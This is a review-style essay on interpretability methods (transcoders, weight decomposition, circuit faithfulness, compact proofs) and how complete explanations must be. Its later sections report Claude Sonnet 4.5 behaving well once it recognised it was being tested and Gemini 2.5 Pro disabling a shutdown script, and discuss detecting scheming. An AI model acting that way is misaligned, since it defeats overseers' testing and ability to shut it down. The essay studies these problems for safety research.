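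Because of the freezing, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

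One prompt contains "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

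Similar tests on Haiku's two pathways for adding 36 and 59 gave less consistent results. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

### Scoring the graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

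- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features.

Suppose the output gets 75 per cent of its input from one feature and 25 per cent from an error node. The feature gets 60 per cent of its own input from a token and 40 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is the share that can be traced back to the prompt, 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The completeness score averages 0.75 for the output and 0.6 for the feature, which gives about 0.69 if the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.75.

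This "completeness" measures how much of the graph has a label, and doesn't show whether the model works as the graph depicts. It involves no ablation, so it differs from the two kinds of completeness that circuit researchers usually test.

For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
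| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score differs more because longer paths have more chances to pass through an error node. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Both scores also depend on the input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that they rose as conversations got longer, but does not settle why.

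To check the graphs against the model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the effect on later ones. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the real model and in the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged substantially over further layers. An edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

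### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is why an attention head attends where it does. The graphs show what information a head moves, but they treat its attention pattern as fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but can't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". That is the key step in an induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

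Error nodes can also hide the mechanism under study. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". When a question mentions a familiar name, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them.

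The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. To get a readable diagram, the researchers group related features by hand, which takes skill and probably loses information.

### When two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths partly by merging repeated features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in layer 1. But the longer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the shorter one did not. Ameisen and colleagues recognised that a cross-layer transcoder might compute the right output through different steps than the model does.

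*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML paper from 2026, demonstrates this in a toy model with weights set by hand. The model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. It has two MLP layers:

1. The first layer has four neurons, two for each pair of inputs. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1), and its partner computes the same thing with a and b swapped. If a and b differ, one of these two outputs 1, and otherwise both output 0. The other two neurons treat c and d in the same way.
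2. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them responded to the four combinations of inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detected when one of the pairs was equal. The transcoder was therefore a lookup table, whereas the real model needs its second step, since cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

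The penalty that keeps features sparse helps to explain the result. For each feature, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's output weights. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that vector has length √4 = 2, while the lengths for four separate features of strength 1 would add up to 4. Writing one feature to several layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using a separate feature for each, so the transcoder can reduce the penalty by computing later results early.

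The researchers looked for the same effect in language models in a longer post on LessWrong. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders for individual layers had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

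The two methods also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". With separate transcoders, the explanation included a group of features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the opposite direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same change shifted the predictions towards words such as "printing" and "licensing". The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

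The toy model proves that cross-layer rewriting can happen, but a lookup table is unusually easy to learn with only 16 inputs. Gemma has no known circuit to compare with, and the researchers accept that the separate transcoders might instead be adding steps the model doesn't take. The evidence that the verb features affect the model's output makes this less likely. Ordinary transcoders can still use a different mechanism from the model's, however. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs such cases using the absolute value function, which two neurons compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

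The most direct proposed fix is to penalise each layer's output weights separately, so that writing to four layers again carries a penalty of 4. One reader of the post had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Using the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid stand-ins by using the neurons' values inside the MLP as nodes, which also made their circuits about a hundred times smaller. Circuits of learned features were at first still somewhat smaller than these neuron circuits, but the difference came from the method for ranking neurons.

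The usual method, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's value in small steps between two inputs and averages its estimated effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues instead froze the nonlinear parts of the model, including attention, so that a single calculation could estimate every neuron's effect. They used this linear version only to rank the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model. With this ranking, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was nearly perfectly faithful on matching verbs to subjects, and removing those neurons destroyed the behaviour almost entirely. The circuits were about as small as those built from learned features.

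They also found that when the model was asked for the capital of the state that a city is in, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their values changed the answer. Cross-layer transcoders had given a similar result in Haiku.

A neuron circuit has no error nodes, because it uses the model's own neurons. However, a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since each of its few units may still be hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, even after they set weak neuron values to zero.

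### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the model's architecture as it is and divide its weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). If v is (1, 0) and u is (2, 3), the piece turns the input (4, 5) into 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12). A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

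A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training rewards this network for keeping the number of needed pieces as small as possible. Training also penalizes pieces that are needed on many inputs, so that unrelated jobs don't end up in the same piece.

The researchers multiply each piece of the model by a number m between its importance, g, and 1. A piece with g = 0, which the model supposedly doesn't need, can be removed fully, partly or not at all, while a piece with g = 1 has to stay. The central requirement is that the model's output remain nearly the same for every permitted choice of m.

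This rule is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Two pieces may cancel each other out, like the constant nodes in Niels and Iván's example. An ordinary circuit could leave out both, since removing them together doesn't change the output. But removing only one does change it, so the stricter rule counts both as needed.

The rule also prevents a trivial solution, in which a decomposition has a separate piece for every training text, built to reproduce the right output on that text, and one more piece for whatever is left. Each text would need only its own piece, and the reconstruction would look perfect, but switching some of the other pieces back on would cause interference. If a decomposition passes the test, the pieces needed for two prompts can be combined and should still work for both. The circuits that Mondorf and colleagues merged lacked this property, as adding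 the swap circuit to the reverse circuit more than halved the reverse circuit's accuracy.

Nobody can test every combination of removals. The method's predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), sampled removals at random and was demonstrated on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the combination that changes the output most.

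### Ten thousand pieces

The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. It split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use after training. An average of 205 pieces were needed at each token position.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With Δ left out, the pieces gave these results:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of its training compute at which the original model had this loss |
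|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Late in training, even small improvements take a lot of computing power. By that standard, the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is large, and much of what the model learned depends on pieces that the method marks as removable.

Deliberate removals do more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after the adversary searched for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, circuit A in the earlier three-word example, which would almost always have output the wrong word, had a divergence of 1.27. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think it should be unlimited. A strong enough adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects of unused pieces, and a method that had to guard against this would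 count almost every piece as needed. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require.

When all four MLP layers were replaced, the pieces preserved the model's performance better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Part of this advantage came from the training objective, because transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output, not the final prediction. When the methods' objectives matched, the pieces no longer led consistently, although the transcoders did worse when tested in ways they hadn't been trained for.

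The number of pieces in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

### Attention shared between heads

The method also splits the attention matrices, so it can address the question that attribution graphs leave open. A head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. A piece can span all the heads in a layer.

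One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both needed on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. A circuit with heads as nodes would have attributed the behaviour to a single head.

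The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent of these boundaries, and different heads cover different distances. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

The method relies on the model using different pieces at different times. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant says the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

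### A pronoun and a bracket

To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues prune further, keeping only the pieces needed for one output. For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent after "lost". The researchers looked for a circuit twice, first without the adversary and then with it:

| Probability of "her" | Circuit found without the adversary | Circuit found with the adversary |
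|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 6 | 150 |
| Only the circuit's pieces on | 89.5% | 100% |
| Random fractions of the other pieces on | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversary chooses the other pieces | under 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six-piece circuit is easy to read. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and promote a pronoun, here "her". But the circuit leaves out the parts of the model that promote other words, and the adversary can use those parts to override it. One warning sign is that the circuit gives the right answer with more confidence than the model does, though someone using ordinary tests would probably accept it for that reason.

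The same prompt with "prince" and "his" needed 160 pieces, 95 of which were in the same places as pieces in the "princess" circuit. The small circuit for "prince" also had six pieces. When the researchers ran those six on the "princess" prompt, the model predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns may be the model's default.

In the second example, the model has to close the angle bracket in "< u , v >", and it gives the closing bracket a probability of 54.7 per cent. The small circuit has 14 pieces and the robust one 158. Removing two especially important MLP pieces from the full model lowered the probability to 4.6 per cent. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it apparently still detected that something was open but could not identify what.

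This example also shows how an ordinary circuit test can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" from the full model cut the probability to 1.5 per cent. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit, with everything else left off, kept the probability near 100 per cent, so by that test this attention layer would be unnecessary. When the adversary chose the other pieces, the same removal lowered the probability to 2.1 per cent, in agreement with the full model.

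Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects most methods that search for small subnetworks. Their evidence is good but comes from a few prompts in one small model. An adversary also puts the model into states that no real input produces, as other ablations can, so some of the 150 pieces may matter only in those states. The larger circuits are also much less readable. The researchers interpreted the main pathways and many individual pieces but did not explain either circuit as a whole.

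### Editing one piece

If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, editing one should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found an MLP piece that is needed almost only after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, and the model's predictions after other colons were largely unaffected.

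The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The edit is therefore useful mainly as a test of the researchers' understanding. They admit that they chose the task because the model had pieces so specific to it.

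### Sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) splits the weights without training a second network. It approximates each matrix as the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, whereas the pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' method can read from and write to all of them. When the researchers replaced one matrix at a time, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 per cent of the data, and its circuits had fewer active connections. They tested it on models of up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small required further training of the nonzero weights. The main tests used mean ablation, so it is unknown whether the circuits would pass adversarial tests.

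### Where the unexplained part goes

Each method leaves an unexplained remainder, but in a different place:

| | Cross-layer transcoders | MLP neurons | Pieces of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal missing from the description | Error nodes, different for every prompt | None, but some neurons may be unreadable | Δ and the pieces marked as removable |
| Why heads attend where they do | Left out | Left out when the nodes are only MLP neurons | Included, as pairs of query and key pieces |
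| How the parts combine | Sums that hold for one prompt | Nonlinear steps, approximated for one prompt | Nonlinear steps, approximated for one prompt |

They all share the limit in the last row. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The pieces in their own method still pass through the MLP's original nonlinear functions, and they have only begun to study how the pieces interact there. A transcoder replaces those functions, so it can compute the answer in a different way from the original model.

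Error nodes can show where a description fails, but they don't reveal cross-layer rewriting. In the Boolean model the transcoder's reconstruction was perfect, so its graph would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both completeness and replacement, even though it leaves out one of the model's two steps.

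## How complete a circuit must be for each use

Every method leaves some of the model unexplained, so researchers have to decide how much they can accept. Many use the convention of 85 per cent faithfulness, but no single figure suits every purpose, and what is left unexplained often matters more than how much. Researchers can predict one mistake while ignoring most of the model, but they can't safely ignore any of it if they want to show that it has no hidden plan.

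### What an average can hide

Suppose a circuit scores 0.97 on 98 per cent of prompts and zero on the other 2 per cent. Its average is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.95, well above the usual standard. But if the 2 per cent are all of one kind, such as prompts in a rare language, the circuit explains nothing about how the model handles that kind. A circuit that scored 0.95 on every prompt would have the same average but would also cover those prompts.

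Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such gaps in three published circuits. They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts, resampled everything outside it from 1,000 other prompts, and measured the KL divergence from the full model for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
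| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit often did worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because romantic subjects activate other parts of the model. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python documentation circuit, the replacement values came from a single prompt with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt it was completing. The Greater-Than circuit had no comparable weakness, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

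The averages in this table are already poor. They are well above the 1.27 of the earlier example circuit, which almost always output the wrong word. One likely reason is that the test was unusually harsh, because the replacement prompts for indirect objects could differ in place and object as well as names. In the original dataset, paired prompts differed only in names.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples are needed to bound the bad cases. With 1,282 independent samples, the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95 per cent probability. Bounding the true 99.9th percentile by the sample's 99.95th, with 99.9 per cent probability, takes 31,236 samples. Neither sample size is enough to bound the worst case. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a particular kind, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing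 none of that kind.

### Predicting a failure

Researchers can correctly predict a model's mistake from a very incomplete circuit, as they did for long lists with the sparse model's bracket circuit. The rest of the model matters only if some part of it, such as a backup head or a second route, could correct the answer on that input. If researchers run the full model and it makes the predicted mistake, nothing outside the circuit was strong enough to prevent it.

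Predicting that a model will not fail is much harder than predicting that it will, because the prediction is wrong if any unexplained component spoils the answer on even one of the inputs covered. The published description of the indirect-object circuit leaves out the object being given, so readers would not expect a necklace to make a difference.

### Editing one behaviour

An edit can go wrong because another route restores the old behaviour or because the edited part also does other jobs, so a circuit description used for editing needs to cover both. Bushnaq and colleagues could change how a model completed emoticons because they had found a piece of the weights that did little else. They couldn't have learned this from a faithfulness score, which measures neither backup routes nor side effects.

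Some useful interventions need no circuit at all. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

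The researchers needed to know what else the subtraction changed, but not how the model recognises tests. The 8 per cent would be too high if the subtraction made the model behave badly for some other reason, and too low if the model still recognised some of the tests. Google DeepMind says that distinguishing such side effects from the intended effect is a core difficulty of this work.

### Certifying accuracy

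A certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, so the researcher has to assume that any unexplained part that could change an answer takes its most harmful value. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers who understand a model well should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

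One study trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 20, 5, 21, 8, it gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 21 and 23 per cent to 20, so the model easily picks 21. Inputs such as 20, 20, 20, 21 are harder, because the three 20s together get 47 per cent of the attention.

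A brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs and requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof checks fewer cases and assumes the worst case for the rest. Gross and colleagues compare this assumption to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the model to the values that most reduce its performance, instead of to zero or an average.

The medium-length proof only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, because of a property of attention. Suppose an input contains 3, 7, 20 and 12, with 12 last. If the model answers 20 for every arrangement of 20, 12 and 3 that ends in 12, and for every such arrangement of 20, 12 and 7, it must also answer 20 for this input. The shortest proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is.

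| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter proof using the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The difference between the last two rows comes from how the proof handles parts that depend on the same number. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's lead by 5 only when that number is small, and another lowers it by 5 only when the number is large. The lead never falls by more than 5, but adding each part's worst case gives a bound of 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this overestimate by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before calculating the worst cases.

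Better understanding also improved the guarantee without making the proof longer. Some short proofs replace the head's full table of attention scores with a single pattern in which attention depends only on the size of the number. The closer a model's table was to that pattern, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation because they measure both its accuracy and its simplicity, though improving one tends to worsen the other.

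A proof can guarantee high average accuracy without examining rare failures. The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. Someone who needs only the average could estimate it with less computation by testing random inputs. A proof is more useful if it covers every input of a kind that matters.

### Small errors that add up

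Small errors with no known pattern are the main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning. Replacing the whole attention table with one simple pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified those matrices separately, the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

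Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound for each layer of a model:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and about 102 after ten. The errors in a real model may largely cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

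### Proofs for other models

Compact proofs have revealed flaws in at least one explanation that ordinary tests seemed to support. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 small non-transformer networks that had learned to combine permutations of five items. They merged two earlier explanations of such networks, one based on matrices and the other on cosets, into a more detailed account. They then tried to write proofs from the new account and from the coset account.

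Each proof starts with an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead in that network, then bounds how much smaller the lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 10 and can shrink by at most 6, the real network is certain to give the right answer. If the bound is 12, the proof can't certify the answer.

Proofs based on the coset account couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of the 100 networks. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and took about a third as long as brute force, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. The researchers inspected that half and found that many didn't fit the new account, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

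Wu and colleagues also repeated an earlier group's interventions on a network that could not have worked as the coset account describes, and the results still supported that account. A successful proof is therefore stronger evidence than a successful intervention. A failed proof is less conclusive, because the coset account contains correct observations and the researchers accept that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

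Guarantees are harder to prove for transformers with MLPs. Even for modular addition, Yip and colleagues could prove only a loose bound. They argue that an unexplained MLP leaves many free parameters, which makes it harder to give guarantees and to detect unusual behaviour.

The most ambitious extension, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, studies a 33-million-parameter language model. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. Researchers could in principle use it to generate proofs automatically instead of writing one by hand for each model and task. So far the method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

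Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron. When the researchers penalised this during training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63 per cent of the full set's performance, up from 10 per cent without the penalty. A stronger penalty concentrated the computation further, but halved the full set's performance in the layer they examined.

### Ruling out a hidden mechanism

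Some researchers hope to check models for scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals. A mechanism for this might do nothing on almost every input, so leaving it out of a circuit would hardly change any score averaged over inputs. For this check, the omitted parts of the model that matter are those that could contain the mechanism.

Suppose researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such a mechanism. They explain 90 per cent of its parts and don't find the mechanism, which they are confident they would recognise. If it was equally likely to be in any part, the chance that the model has it falls to 2.4 per cent. But if there was an 80 per cent chance that any such mechanism would be in the unexplained tenth, perhaps because complicated behaviour is harder to explain, then explaining the same 90 per cent lowers the chance that the model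 has it only to 17 per cent.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated how much of a model's performance an explanation would have to recover. Ryan Greenblatt suggested about 99 per cent for large models. If predicting words from their frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2, then GPT-3.5 achieves 98 per cent of GPT-4's improvement over the baseline (4.9 of 5 points). An explanation of GPT-4 that recovers 98 per cent of that improvement might therefore cover only what GPT-3.5 could already do.

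Greenblatt therefore proposed scoring an explanation by how much training compute it would take to reach the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues later scored their pieces of weights this way. Buck Shlegeris, another sceptic in the debate, suggested testing directly whether explanations capture what makes large models capable. Researchers would take a task that a small model can't do and look for a circuit that preserves 80 per cent of the large model's advantage over the small one.

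Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed that the comparison with GPT-3.5 was compelling but doubted that researchers need 99 per cent. The important differences between the two models may be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study separately. Some of the missing performance may also come from ablations that disturb the model rather than from an undiscovered algorithm. But Nanda accepted a standard of about 99.9 per cent for the ambitious plan of listing all of a model's features and confirming that none is deceptive.

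Even a complete list might not be enough to rule out scheming. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt argues that a huge program could consist of understandable parts and still scheme through interactions that nobody foresaw. Greenblatt thought that even successful interpretability research was unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. Finding scheming could be much easier than ruling it out, since a single input that makes the model try to take over would be strong evidence of scheming.

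The sceptics' argument is strongest here, because a circuit can have a high average score and still miss the one mechanism that matters. The argument is weak when researchers can check a predicted failure or measure the effects of an edit. For those uses, Greenblatt raises a different objection, that a simpler method such as a trained probe might work equally well.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that most of interpretability's value lies in guaranteeing that researchers haven't missed anything. If developers keep changing a model until their tools find no problem, they select for problems that the tools can't find. If every design has the same flaw and a tool detects it nine times out of ten, developers can expect a flawed design to pass after about ten attempts.

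That argument applies strongly to certifying that a model is safe, but only weakly to diagnosing a known problem. Anthropic's researchers learned something important about Sonnet 4.5 from one direction in its internal state, without any guarantee about the rest. In a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues' debate, Wentworth also recommends looking for one kind of partial finding, a small set of variables that determines an outcome so precisely that researchers can ignore everything else. Rohin Shah replied that circuit researchers already look for this, but can't reach 99 per cent while keeping the set small.

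### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

These disagreements affect what researchers choose to work on. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field. Pragmatic researchers judge partial understanding by what it lets them do, while ambitious researchers try to understand the whole mechanism.

Nanda's team moved to the pragmatic side after working on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mainly measuring how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The errors shrank, but nobody knew how small they had to be for any given use. The team learned more by trying to use the features. It had expected detectors built from them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers discover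 things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

The team also considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach because of self-repair and approximation errors that show no sign of disappearing. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Judging by results works best when researchers can observe the result directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutdown came first, it always complied. They didn't need to trace a circuit, which would have taken much longer.

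Testing tools on practical tasks is weakest for ruling out a hidden mechanism, because researchers can only score a tool on problems they already know how to recognise. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more broadly that researchers who pursue both understanding and high scores on practical tasks end up neglecting understanding.

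Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, argues for the ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program. Studying a model's mechanism might show whether it is scheming even when external tests don't. Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on future models, which may be very different from current ones.

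The networks that combine permutations support Gao's view on certification. The coset account's observations about the neurons were correct, but it left too much unspecified to guarantee a single answer. The ambitious approach is much less useful, however, for an urgent problem in a frontier model. Sparse training takes too much compute at that scale, and Gao concedes that existing methods score zero on the strictest existing measures. Gao would keep making the measures stricter as methods improve, while DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by the same practical tasks as everything else.
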